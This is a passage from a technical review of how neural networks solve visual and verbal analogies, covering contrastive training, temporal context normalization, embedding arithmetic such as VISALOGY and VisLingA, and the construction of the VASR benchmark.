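The researchers repeated the experiment on new pairs of domains with three other network designs to see whether the effect depended on the network. Half of the test problems had contrasting options and half had random ones. Each figure is an average over ten networks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network | Trained by contrast | Trained on random options |
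|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 90% (1) | 79% (9) |
| ResNet-50, all nine panels at once | 82% (2) | 77% (10) |
| ResNet-50, one option at a time | 89% (1) | 75% (14) |
| WReN, one option at a time | 95% (2) | 72% (21) |

The recurrent network's scores are higher than expected from the appendix, where its results on the two kinds of problem average about 79% and 65%. The differences between the columns are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores. Contrastive training helped every design, and WReN went from last place to first.

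It also made the results far more consistent. With random options, a network's test accuracy fluctuated during training, and some networks generalized well while others with the same design did not. Hill and colleagues conclude that many settings of a network's weights fit the training problems, but only some carry over to new domains. Training with random options does not favor those settings.

They also examined the recurrent network's hidden state, the 64 numbers that summarize what it has processed so far, just before it received an option. In contrast-trained networks, the clusters of states for different rules were on average 5.2 units apart, out of a possible 8, and those for different domains were only 1.8 apart. So a progression in shape size and a progression in line colour produced similar states, while a progression and an XOR produced different ones.

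This is suggestive, but networks trained on random options had distances of 4.4 and 2.0, which are not very different given standard deviations of about 2. Those networks also grouped problems mainly by rule, although their training did little to encourage use of the source. Clustering by rule shows that a network contains the information, but not that its answer depends on it.

### Does the method require knowing the rules in advance?

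To make contrasting options, a designer has to know every rule the generator uses. This is easy for synthetic panels but impossible for most other material. The paper addresses this limitation with experiments on a task that uses numbers instead of images.

Each problem there consists of sets of vectors. A vector is a list of whole numbers, and each position in the list serves as a domain. The rule is a function such as the minimum, maximum, sum or range. For example, the source might give the sizes 4, 7 and 2 with the answer 2, and the target might give the brightnesses 9, 5 and 6. The rule is the minimum, so the answer is 5. Contrasting options would be 9 (the maximum), 20 (the sum) and 4 (the range). As before, the test used pairs of domains that had not occurred in training.

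Hill and colleagues compared several ways of producing the wrong options:

| Wrong options in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Built by hand from the other rules | 89% |
| Random, keeping those the network scored highest | 77% |
| Proposed by a second network | 62% |
| As in the second row, but excluding any that happened to follow a rule | 43% |
| Random | 25% |

The second network, the proposal model, received only the target and learned to suggest wrong answers that the first network would score highly. The two networks trained against each other. Without the source, the proposal model could not determine which rule was correct, so its best strategy was to suggest numbers that followed some rule. It was not given the rules and had to learn them.

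This partly answers the objection, because a learned source of wrong options took the network from chance to 62% without anyone telling it the rules. The 43% result shows that much of the benefit of the 77% method came from random numbers often happening to match what a designer would have built by hand. The researchers acknowledge that random images would hardly ever do so. Their proposal model would also have a harder task with images, because any whole number is a legitimate option in the number task, while a proposed picture would first have to look like a picture. They did not try the model on the panels. Later designers of tests with photographs instead selected hard distractors from existing images.

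### Moving away from the training range

Accuracy in the table was lowest on extrapolation, where the test panels were only just outside the training range. Webb and colleagues designed VAEC to measure how accuracy changes with distance from that range. Its problems show green squares related by equal steps. The squares have 42 levels each of brightness, size, horizontal position and vertical position, and only one of these properties varies within a problem.

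The test has two regimes. The translation regime divides the 42 levels into six regions of seven. Region 1 has small, dim squares towards the upper left, and Region 6 has large, bright ones towards the lower right. A network trains on Region 1 and is tested on Regions 2 to 6. In the scale regime, it trains on the same levels, 1 to 7, and is tested on those levels multiplied by each whole number from two to six. This also increases the steps between squares, so a step from level 1 to level 3 in training becomes a step from 6 to 18 at the largest scale.

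There are seven options, so chance is about 14%, but simple guessing rules can do better. Each region has seven levels, so seven different options must show all of them, and small steps fit into seven levels in more ways than large ones. If all valid problems are equally common, a solver who looks only at C and picks the next level up or down will be right about a quarter of the time. A solver who also notices whether the level rises or falls from A to B, and always guesses the smallest step in that direction, will be right about 40% of the time, so scores below 40% can be reached without measuring the step.

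### Normalizing within a problem

Webb and colleagues drew on a comparison with physics, where laws found on Earth also hold in distant galaxies because they don't depend on absolute position. Likewise, whether four squares form an analogy depends only on the differences between their levels. The team therefore removed the absolute levels before the network compared the images, using a step they call temporal context normalization (TCN).

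The network resembles the recurrent one described above. It turns A, B, C and one option into embeddings and passes them to a recurrent network that gives the option a score. TCN comes between these two stages. Take one number in the embedding, and let *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and *z*₄ be its values for the four images. With *T* = 4, TCN computes their mean and spread,

*μ* = (1/*T*) Σ *z*ⱼ  and  *σ* = √( (1/*T*) Σ (*z*ⱼ − *μ*)² + *ε* ),

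and replaces each value by

TCN(*z*ⱼ) = *γ* (*z*ⱼ − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*.

Here *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and *γ* and *β* are learned adjustments that start at 1 and 0. The network applies this formula separately to each number in the embedding and for each option.

Suppose one number in the embedding equals the level of the square's size. The following table shows what TCN does to it, with *γ* and *β* at their starting values.

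| Problem | Levels of A, B, C and the option | *μ* | *σ* | After TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, right option | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 3.5 | 1.80 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| Region 6, right option | 36, 38, 39, 41 | 38.5 | 1.80 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| Largest scale, right option | 6, 18, 24, 36 | 21 | 10.82 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| Training, wrong option | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 3.75 | 2.17 | −1.27, −0.35, 0.12, 1.50 |

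The first three rows come out identical, so the recurrent network receives the same input for the problem in Region 6 as for one it has already processed. The wrong option is still recognizable because the gap between A and B is now 0.92 and the gap between C and the option is 1.39, whereas both gaps are 1.11 in a correct analogy. TCN also removes irrelevant information. If a number is the same for all four images, as one for brightness would be here, subtracting the mean turns it into zero.

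In practice, the embedding has to be learned, and the part of the network that produces it was trained only on small, dim squares near one corner. If its outputs level off for large squares, or vary erratically, the normalized values will not match those from training. This is why the results are worse than the table suggests. The figures below are average accuracies over eight networks, in per cent.

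| Regime | Normalization | 1 (training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | TCN | 99.1 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Translation | Over four images from different problems | 83.4 | 56.1 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Translation | Layer normalization, in the recurrent network | 100.0 | 52.1 | 44.5 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Translation | Batch normalization | 99.5 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
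| Translation | None | 94.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Scale | TCN | 98.8 | 77.8 | 61.2 | 54.4 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| Scale | Layer normalization, in the recurrent network | 100.0 | 44.1 | 28.1 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Scale | None | 94.4 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Without normalization, a network that solved 95% of its training problems did no better in the next region than guessing a neighbour of C. Batch normalization, a standard method that rescales each number by its average over a batch of unrelated problems, helped only slightly. In every region, TCN scored above the 40% that knowing the direction alone would give, but at the largest scale the margin was less than ten points.

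Accuracy also depended on which property varied. In Region 6, TCN networks scored 87% when brightness changed, 77% for size, 57% for vertical position and 37% for horizontal position. Webb and colleagues suggest that brightness is easiest because it is already a number in the image, and that position is hardest because convolutional networks tend to discard it. With TCN, the embeddings' main direction of variation followed the square's actual level in nearly a straight line, and the relationship was much the same in the test regions. Without normalization, the relationship bent back on itself in training and took a different form in the test regions.

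One could object that TCN builds the answer into the network, since VAEC tests whether a solver can ignore a shift or a change of scale, and TCN subtracts the shift and divides out the scale. The researchers reply that TCN acts on embeddings rather than on squares, so nothing guaranteed that the network would learn embeddings in which a larger square is a larger number. This is a reasonable defence of the result as a finding about learning, but the result is weaker evidence that networks can discover for themselves what to ignore, because the researchers must also specify which images belong together. When they normalized over groups of five images, so that each group mixed two problems, accuracy fell to 55% in training and to between 32% and 42% elsewhere.

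TCN also helped on Hill and colleagues' extrapolation problems, which involve several objects, irrelevant variation and changes of domain. Webb and colleagues added TCN while keeping the contrastive training and the recurrent network. The score rose from 62% to 67.6% when they normalized over the whole problem, and to 74.2% when they normalized the source and target separately, which suits this test better because the source has familiar values and the target has new ones. Ordinary batch normalization gave 66.1%, so about a third of the larger gain did not depend on TCN.

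### Later networks built for relations

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to improve results by building panel comparison into the network's design. Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared three later networks with the original recurrent one on the problems with contrasting options. Neural Structure Mapping (2022) separates perception from reasoning. PredRNet (2023) predicts a panel and compares it with the options. PoNG (2025), which Małkiński and Mańdziuk designed, processes rows and pairs of rows with shared weights and includes TCN.

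| New in the test | Recurrent network, 2019 | Neural Structure Mapping, 2022 | PredRNet, 2023 | PoNG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of domains | 87% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| Line type as target | 76% | 79% | 82% | 78% |
| Shape colour as target | 78% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Values between those in training | 93% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Values beyond those in training | 62% | 74% | 72% | 68% |

New pairings of familiar domains and values inside the training range are nearly solved, but accuracy on entirely new target domains has improved by only a few points in six years. On extrapolation, none of the later networks clearly beats the 74.2% that the plain recurrent network reached with TCN in 2020. PoNG also contains TCN but scores lower, so the normalization does not guarantee that accuracy in a different network. TCN did help PoNG on a related task, a version of RAVEN's matrices in which an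 attribute stays constant during training and follows some other rule in the test. Removing TCN lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 75.4% when that attribute was colour, and from 73.5% to 66.6% when it was size. Removing it made no difference on ordinary matrices of the same type.

The amount of training data also affects which network scores best. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2023), in *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems*, trained networks on 42,000 of the analogy problems instead of 600,000. WReN, the strongest design in the original comparison, came last with 73.6%, behind the recurrent network with 88.1% and their own more flexible design, SCAR, with 92.9%. Training WReN on matrices beforehand raised its score to 83.3%, which suggests that some of what it learns from matrices helps with analogies. The same preparation did not improve the recurrent network's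 score.

*Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code* (Mondal, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher extrapolation scores, but on a simpler task. Its problems are modelled on VAEC but use points on a plane instead of pictures. The solver has to choose D from seven points so that the step from C to D matches the step from A to B. The network receives each point in a code based on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations. The code repeats across the plane, much as a clock dial repeats every twelve hours, so a step learned in one part of the plane can look the same far away.

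The code has nine spatial frequencies. Before learning the task, the network selects the frequency at which the cells vary most and overlap least over the training points. With this selection, accuracy was nearly perfect in all nine test regions, for both shifted and enlarged problems. Results were similar whether a recurrent network or a transformer made the comparison. Accuracy outside the training region was poor when the network used the whole code. Applying TCN to the same code also worked considerably worse than selecting a frequency.

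This shows that the comparison extrapolates easily once the representation is right. It doesn't show how to get such a representation from an image, because Mondal and colleagues assumed a code that already covered every location in the test. The networks on VAEC had to learn such a code from a small corner of the range.

A different approach limits what the comparing part of a network can receive. *The Relational Bottleneck*, as *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) names the principle, lets only the similarities between objects through. One such network, CoRelNet, computes a table of numbers,

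*R*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢ is the embedding of object *i* and the dot stands for the inner product, a measure of how similar two embeddings are. Only this table goes on to the part that chooses the answer. For a cat, a cup and a cat, the table records that the first and third objects match and the second differs. A tree, a shoe and a tree give nearly the same table, so a network that has learned the pattern on cats and cups should recognize it at once.

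An earlier network, ESBN, does something similar, but it processes one object at a time and uses an external memory. Its developers reported almost perfect generalization to new objects on several tasks, including judging whether two objects are the same. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) introduced CoRelNet and reports that this simpler design generalizes more robustly than ESBN. These tasks are easier than VAEC in one respect, because telling same from different doesn't require measuring a step.

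*Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives evidence that ESBN's success came from a shortcut in its test icons. Ten newly trained copies of ESBN quickly learned a version of the same-different task with centred objects and generalized perfectly to new objects. When two identical icons are centred, they match pixel for pixel, so a network can detect the match without representing either as an object. Other researchers had already found in 2022 that ESBN performs much worse when objects move, the images contain noise, or the background changes colour, although none of these changes affects whether two objects are the same.

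## Solving image analogies by adding and subtracting embeddings

The networks for synthetic panels and green squares needed a trained component to compare embeddings and score each option. If the embeddings have the right arrangement, plain arithmetic can do that job. The idea comes from word embeddings. In 2013 researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". For images, let *f*(X) be the embedding of image X. The solver computes

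*p* = *f*(B) − *f*(A) + *f*(C).

The difference *f*(B) − *f*(A), called the offset, represents the relation between A and B. Adding it to *f*(C) applies that relation to C and gives the point *p*. This point rarely matches the embedding of an actual image, so the solver either picks the candidate nearest to *p* or passes *p* to a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures or words.

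### Four cases in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which roughly represent the kind of animal and the lightness of its coat. A brown bear is at (1, 1), a white bear at (1, 4) and a brown dog at (5, 1). Then *p* = (1, 4) − (1, 1) + (5, 1) = (5, 4), and a white dog at (5.5, 4) is the obvious choice.

The animals' positions vary in the table, but the candidates are always a white dog, a second photograph of the brown dog with the same embedding as C, and a second photograph of the white bear with the same embedding as B.

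| Case | A, B, C | *p* | White dog at | Distance to white dog | Distance to brown dog | Distance to white bear | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets agree | (1, 1), (1, 4), (5, 1) | (5, 4) | (5.5, 4) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | White dog |
| A and B close together | (1, 1), (1, 2), (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (6, 4) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Brown dog |
| A and C close together | (1, 1), (1, 4), (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, 5) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | White bear |
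| Offsets disagree, brown dog excluded | (1, 1), (1, 2), (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (6, 1) | 1.4 | – | 4.0 | White dog |

The wrong choices follow from the formula. The distance from *p* to C equals the distance between A and B, so when A and B are close together, *p* lands near C and a lookalike of C is chosen. Likewise, the distance from *p* to B equals the distance between A and C. In the last case, the white dog is the right answer, but it is chosen only because it is the nearest remaining candidate. The offset from A to B points straight up, while the offset from C to the white dog points sideways.

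(The table uses straight-line distance. Most researchers use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors from the origin, and the same problem arises.)

For word analogies, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that when every word was a possible answer, the nearest one to *p* was C in 93% of cases and B in 5%. Researchers therefore usually exclude A, B and C, and with that rule the arithmetic solved 60% of the problems in one set of embeddings. But taking the nearest neighbour of C solved 24%, and leaving out A, so that *p* = *f*(B) + *f*(C), solved 31%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of C was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) identifies the central problem as the offsets, which vary too much between pairs to bring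 *p* closer to D than to C.

### Training a network so that addition works

Word embeddings acquired this property as a by-product of learning from text, but in 2015 Reed and colleagues trained an image network specifically to have it. Their encoder *f* turns pictures into embeddings, and their decoder *g* does the reverse. Training minimizes the squared difference between the correct picture D and the output *g*(*f*(B) − *f*(A) + *f*(C)).

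Reed and colleagues expected adding and subtracting embeddings to fail for rotation. Suppose the embedding places four views of an object, a quarter turn apart, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The offset for a quarter turn from the starting view is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is correct, but adding it again gives (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 0). Four quarter turns should restore the original picture, but adding the same nonzero vector four times cannot return to the starting point. The decoder could in principle learn to correct for this, though Reed and colleagues thought that would make training much harder.

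They therefore tried two other versions, in which the step depends on C as well as on the offset:

| Variant | What the network adds to *f*(C) |
|---|---|
| Additive | *f*(B) − *f*(A) |
| Multiplicative | *W*(*f*(B) − *f*(A), *f*(C)), a learned sum of products of the two vectors' entries |
| Deep | *h*(*f*(B) − *f*(A), *f*(C)), where *h* is a small neural network |

The test images showed four shapes in eight colours, at four sizes, 25 positions and 24 angles. The network inferred a change from A and B and applied it to C up to four times in a row. These are the squared pixel errors, where lower is better:

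| Variant | Rotation, 1 step | Rotation, 4 steps | Scaling, 1 step | Scaling, 4 steps | Translation, 1 step | Translation, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8.39 | 21.5 | 5.57 | 14.6 | 5.44 | 7.45 |
| Multiplicative | 8.04 | 14.2 | 4.36 | 14.8 | 4.24 | 6.90 |
| Deep | 1.98 | 2.87 | 3.97 | 11.9 | 3.84 | 4.61 |

The additive version moves shapes tolerably well but rotates them poorly, even by a single step. The multiplicative version could in principle also represent rotation as a circle, and Reed and colleagues suspect it was just hard to train. All three versions did badly on the fourth scaling step, presumably because each shape has only four sizes, so a fourth step goes beyond the familiar ones.

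The other two datasets were more complicated. One had 672 video-game characters, or sprites, each performing five animations seen from four sides, and the task was to transfer a pose to a character that was not in the training set. The additive network had an average error of 56.0. A second design divided the embedding into units for identity and units for pose, so it could combine one character's identity with another's pose. Its error was no lower (56.5) until the researchers also trained the identity units to recognize attributes such as hair and armour, which reduced it to 23.0. With only six examples of a new animation, dividing the embedding helped even without this extra training, giving an error of 19.3 against 42.8 for addition. Part of that advantage came from averaging several views of the character, which the additive network could not do.

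The third dataset had 199 car models, each rendered at 24 angles. The deep variant could keep rotating a car it hadn't been trained on in either direction, although the evidence is pictures rather than error figures. Recombining identity and pose can't do this alone, because it only copies a pose already shown in one of the inputs.

### VISALOGY: comparing directions

In the same year, Sadeghi and colleagues took the approach to photographs and had the network choose an image instead of drawing one. They passed all four images through copies of AlexNet, a 2012 network for recognizing objects, with the same weights in each copy. They then scaled each difference to length 1:

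*x*(A, B) = (*f*(B) − *f*(A)) / ‖*f*(B) − *f*(A)‖.

With *d* as the distance between *x*(A, B) and *x*(C, D), the training loss was max(*d* − 0.2, 0) for a correct analogy and max(0.4 − *d*, 0) for an incorrect one. The loss was therefore zero if the two directions were within 0.2 of each other for a correct analogy, or at least 0.4 apart for an incorrect one. The 0.2 margin was a late addition to the usual loss, which pulls correct pairs together without limit. It made little difference on familiar types of analogy but considerably improved results on unfamiliar ones.

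To answer a question, the network ranks each candidate by how closely the direction from C to the candidate matches the direction from A to B. This avoids some of the failures in the table of animals. When A and B are close together, the white dog now ranks first, because its direction from C has a cosine of 0.95 with the offset and a copy of C has no direction. When A and C are close together, the white bear still ranks first. Because this method ignores length, it can't distinguish one step along a straight line from two.

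The synthetic half of the test used 1,393 chair styles from 31 viewpoints, and the relation in each analogy was a change of viewpoint. Training used 1,000 styles and 16 viewpoints, and the test used only the remaining ones. Each question had one correct image among 100 to 2,000 distractors. VISALOGY's network did much better than both the original AlexNet and a version that the researchers had retrained to recognize viewpoints.

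The photographs came from web searches for 112 phrases combining 14 categories with 22 properties, such as colours or the actions of animals. About 7,500 images were kept. These gave 756 types of analogy, of which 18 attribute types and 12 action types were held back. Each question had about four correct images among 250 distractors. The network again beat AlexNet on both familiar and held-back types, but by a smaller margin. When a single network handled attributes and actions together, its lead in the top five was 5% on familiar types. The paper presents nearly all its results as curves, so it gives few exact scores to compare with later work.

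Only the combination was new in a held-back type. As with substitutions generally, a solver could also find the answer without A. *Contextual Visual Similarity* (2016) proposes answering these questions from similarity cues "instead of discovering the mapping" from A to B. Sadeghi and colleagues compared their network with other embeddings but not with a version that ignored A, so it is unclear how much the offset contributed.

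### Embeddings that nobody trained for analogies

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) added and subtracted CLIP's image embeddings, then used the result to steer GPT-2, a language model, to write the answer in words. For example, taking the embedding of a picture of Barack Obama, subtracting that of the American flag and adding that of the German flag gave "Angela Merkel".

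On 320 problems about capitals, leaders, companies, buildings and foods, the first five generated words included the right one 28% to 33% of the time. Some misses were close, such as Sydney for Canberra. Reversing a subtraction did not always work. Subtracting a skateboard from a skateboarding tournament gave "The event", but subtracting the tournament from the skateboard gave "schematic fossil view". Bitton and colleagues later tried embedding arithmetic on a test that used photographs of situations. The leading models of the time scored about 53% on this test with carefully chosen distractors, according to its Hugging Face page.

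### VisLingA: the same analogies in words and in photographs

In October 2026, Gideoni and colleagues used embedding arithmetic to study whether vision and language networks arrive at the same representation of the world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, predicts that they will do so as they improve.

Their dataset, VisLingA, has about 5 to 10 photographs from Wikimedia Commons for each word in a standard 2013 list of analogies. They dropped words with too few photographs, along with plurals, present participles and adverbs, because "car" and "cars" would mostly have the same photographs. That left 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts. Each model ranks the concepts by closeness to *p*, using the average of each concept's photographs for the vision models. The score is how often the correct concept is in the top ten.

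Every text model ranked the correct concept in the top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Random ordering would do so only 1.3% of the time, so a score somewhat below 45% still reflects a good deal of structure. The correct concept's average rank was worse than 100 for every vision model, compared with 373.5 for random ordering. The vision models' scores rose slightly with model size. CLIP's image networks were the best of the vision models and its text networks were the worst of the text models, probably because training them together made them more similar.

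### From missing analogies to a missing map

The researchers connect these scores to vision-language models, many of which use a simple adapter, often a linear map, to turn image embeddings into something a language model can use. Let *v*ᵢ be the vector for concept *i* in one model and *w*ᵢ its vector in another. They prove that a linear map *T* with *T*(*v*ᵢ) = *w*ᵢ for every concept exists if and only if

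whenever Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = 0, also Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = 0.

They call such sums generalized analogies, for example zebra = horse + stripes. An ordinary analogy is the special case *v*(A) − *v*(B) − *v*(C) + *v*(D) = 0. One direction of the proof is short because a linear map preserves sums and sends zero to zero, so any sum that equals zero before the map also equals zero after it.

Sharing ordinary analogies does not guarantee a linear map from one model to another. Suppose one model represents A, B, C and D as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another represents them as (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both. But D is four times A only in the first model, so no linear map leads from the first to the second. The second model contains information that the first lacks.

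Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map between text and vision preserves the concepts, because text has analogies that vision lacks. But the theorem only rules out a map from text to vision, whereas an adapter goes from vision to text. In the example just given, dropping the second number is a linear map from vision to text. Ruling out a map in that direction would require combinations that cancel in vision but not in text.

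The theorem also concerns exact equality, while measured analogies are only approximate. Many vision networks produce embeddings of 768 or 1,024 numbers, which is more than the 746 concepts. The concept vectors then normally have no combinations that cancel exactly, so a map that fits all of them must exist. That map might only memorize the list, so the important test is whether a map learned on some concepts works for others.

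The researchers tested exactly this. They joined a vision network that recognizes zebras to a language model that can describe them, and removed everything showing or mentioning zebras from the paired images and captions used to train the adapter. They did the same with other concepts, including bananas, pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes:

| Model | Detects the concept when trained on all pairs | Detects it when trained without those pairs |
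|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| Small retrieval model | 81.0% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an image-only vision network | 87.3% | 21.5% |

More complex adapters barely helped the small models. The LLaVA figure may be too high, since stricter filtering of the training pairs roughly halved it. This experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper because the researchers changed one thing and the predicted failure followed. But it applies to concepts absent from the paired data, so it is weak evidence about a model that has seen plenty of captioned images of zebras.

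The link between misalignment and other failures is weaker. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision networks, and measured how far the vision and language networks agreed about which items are close neighbours. Models with better agreement tended to do better on four tests of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On Bongard puzzles, which the researchers describe as geometric visual analogies, the correlation was close to zero. They had included these puzzles as a control because they considered reasoning to be the obstacle there, but this means the only analogy test in the comparison provides no evidence that misalignment causes failures. Also, 26 of the 37 vision networks were retrained versions of standard ones, so they are not 37 independent cases. The researchers acknowledge that most of this evidence is circumstantial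 and that they have not shown that better alignment removes the failures.

### Does a missing offset mean a missing relation?

VisLingA's analogies suit words much better than photographs. The categories that Gideoni and colleagues kept contain 16,164 problems, by Linzen's count of the original list. Just over half concern capitals, US cities or currencies, and another 1,599 pair a country with its adjective, such as Albania and Albanian. Most of the rest are grammatical, such as "bad" and "worst". Only the 506 problems about gender, such as boy and girl, are easy to picture. VisLingA's concepts include "smartest", "unreasonable" and "swam", and it is hard to think of a photograph that shows "swam" rather than "swimming".

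Gideoni and colleagues recognize that many of these concepts are hard to capture in images. This is part of their finding, since they argue that pictures and text carry different information, but it limits what the scores can show about vision models. If a network gives no consistent offset from photographs of Abuja to photographs of Nigeria, the photographs may simply not show the connection.

Some of the gap may also come from the neighbourhoods that Linzen described. Text models may place a capital so close to its country that the capital ranks in the top ten whatever the offset. The paper reports no baseline that ignores A, or both A and B, so the size of this effect is unknown.

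There is a deeper problem with treating an equal offset as the definition of a relation, because many relations cannot have one. If Chicago and Springfield are both to Illinois as a city is to its state, equal offsets require

*v*(Illinois) − *v*(Chicago) = *v*(Illinois) − *v*(Springfield),

which is possible only if Chicago and Springfield have the same vector. Linzen makes this point about US cities, where reversing the direction of the problems cut accuracy from 69% to 17%. Mirror images are another example. Flipping a picture twice restores it, so the offset for a flip would have to equal its own opposite, and the only such vector is zero. A network with a perfectly regular representation of flips or rotations would therefore fail this test, much as Reed and colleagues' additive variant failed at rotation while the deep variant succeeded.

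Offsets work best for substitutions of visible properties. If an embedding is the sum of a part for the animal and a part for the colour, subtracting the embedding of a brown bear from that of a white bear cancels the animal part, so the offset is the same as for dogs. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) measured how nearly this holds in CLIP and other vision networks, using synthetic images with known properties. Such sums accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Networks whose embeddings were closer to such sums were also better at recognizing new combinations of familiar properties. Embeddings therefore partly have the structure that this arithmetic needs, at least for properties like shape, size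 and colour.

Embedding offsets can also capture more abstract changes. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. They took the offset between the embeddings of the two grids in a single example and assigned it to whichever of 794 rules had the nearest average offset. This method was 87.2% accurate with DINOv3, a vision network trained without text, compared with 43.9% for raw pixels and 38.3% for an untrained network. Trained networks stayed above 75% even when every example was recoloured at random so that colour could not identify the rule. Recognizing one of 794 known rules is easier than applying it, but adding a rule's average offset to a new grid's embedding also helped to find the correct output.

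Another option is to drop the arithmetic and ask a model about the relation. In *Multi-modal Reasoning with LLMs for Visual Semantic Arithmetic*, Xu, Ji and Chen (2026) built a set of more than 1,500 easily pictured pairs covering 18 relations, such as "part of" and "made of". They point out that training an image of an egg and the word "egg" to have similar embeddings doesn't ensure that the offset from egg to chicken is the same for images as for words. They therefore used the images to ask a vision-language model questions, and after further training on such questions, it did much better than embedding arithmetic. The lack of a consistent offset is therefore poor evidence that a model can't find the relation. However, the result doesn't show that the image embeddings contained the relation, because a model that can name the egg and the chicken could infer the relation from what it has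 learned from text.

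## Photographs of situations: changing one role in a scene

The photographs in VISALOGY mostly show one object with one property, such as a white bear. Those in VASR (Visual Analogies of Situation Recognition) show events with several participants, and the source pair differs in one participant or in the activity. Bitton and colleagues made the test in 2022 from photographs that already had detailed labels, so a program could do most of the work. They also measured how well a solver does with only part of each problem, a check missing from VISALOGY. (Their paper writes A:A′::B:B′, so its A′ is B here and its B is C.)

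### From role labels to analogies

The labels come from imSitu, a set of 125,000 photographs found through Google image search. Each photograph has a verb and the roles that go with it. For instance, a picture of someone swinging over a river has "swinging" as its verb, a person as agent, a rope as item and the river as place.

In each VASR problem, one of six roles changes: the agent, verb, item, tool, vehicle or victim. The agent is whoever or whatever acts, the verb is the activity, the item is the thing acted on, and the tool is what the agent uses, such as a hammer to hit a nail.

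Write X(*r*) for whatever fills role *r* in image X. Four images form an analogy when *r* changes from *u* to *v* in both pairs, and every other role *s* stays the same within each pair:

A(*r*) = C(*r*) = *u*,  B(*r*) = D(*r*) = *v*,  A(*s*) = B(*s*),  C(*s*) = D(*s*).

Only the value *u* connects A with C, so a man on a rope can go with a man feeling cold.

The program found about seven million pairs of photographs that differed in a single labelled role. Most of them also differed in ways the labels did not record, and the filters kept only about 23% of the pairs.

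The first filter uses only words and relies on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. It keeps a pair if the two values fall directly under the same listed concept (businessman and businesswoman), if they are separate kinds of one thing (cat and dog), or if they belong to different groups among people, animals and objects (bike and cat). This removed 40% of the pairs, including "person" and "worker". Dropping pairs in which the changed object was tiny removed another 4%.

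The remaining filters use CLIP, a pair of networks that matches images with captions. The first check cuts out the changed object from each photograph and uses CLIP to match it with one of two captions, such as "A photo of a statue" and "A photo of a man". That pair passes because each caption clearly fits its own picture. The second check does the same with whole photographs and full sentences. An excavator and a rock crusher passed the first check but failed the second, because CLIP matched both photographs with the sentence about the excavator.

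The program assembled more than 500,000 analogies from the surviving pairs. For the test set, the researchers favoured changes that were rare in the training data, such as replacing a giraffe with a monkey rather than a man with a monkey.

### What each wrong answer blocks

In the man-to-monkey problem, a solver has to see that the man swinging on a rope in A has become a monkey in B, then apply that change to the man feeling cold in C. The hard distractors are meant to catch anyone who skips either step:

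| Option | Monkey, as in B? | Situation as in C? | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenes that resemble C | No | Largely | A solver who never worked out what changed from A to B |
| A monkey doing something else | Yes | No | A solver who found the monkey but didn't apply the change to C |
| A monkey feeling cold | Yes | Yes | A solver who took both steps |

To find such pictures, the program measures how much the labels of two images overlap:

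similarity(X, Y) = (roles with the same value in X and Y) / (roles that occur in X or Y).

Suppose the labels for C are man, shivering and outdoors. An image of a woman shivering outdoors shares two of the three labels, so the similarity is 2/3. For each test problem, the program collects 40 images that resemble B or C in this way and keeps three that pass the filters.

These distractors stop a solver who looks only at B or only at C, but not one who combines the monkey from B with the cold from C and ignores A. Substitutions generally have this weakness. The options alone may also hint at the answer. In the table, two options have a monkey and three have roughly the right situation, but only the correct one has both, so it has the most in common with the rest. Answers in the original RAVEN could be guessed in much the same way. Bitton and colleagues did not report a run with the options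 alone, so nobody knows how well this guess would work.

### What people chose

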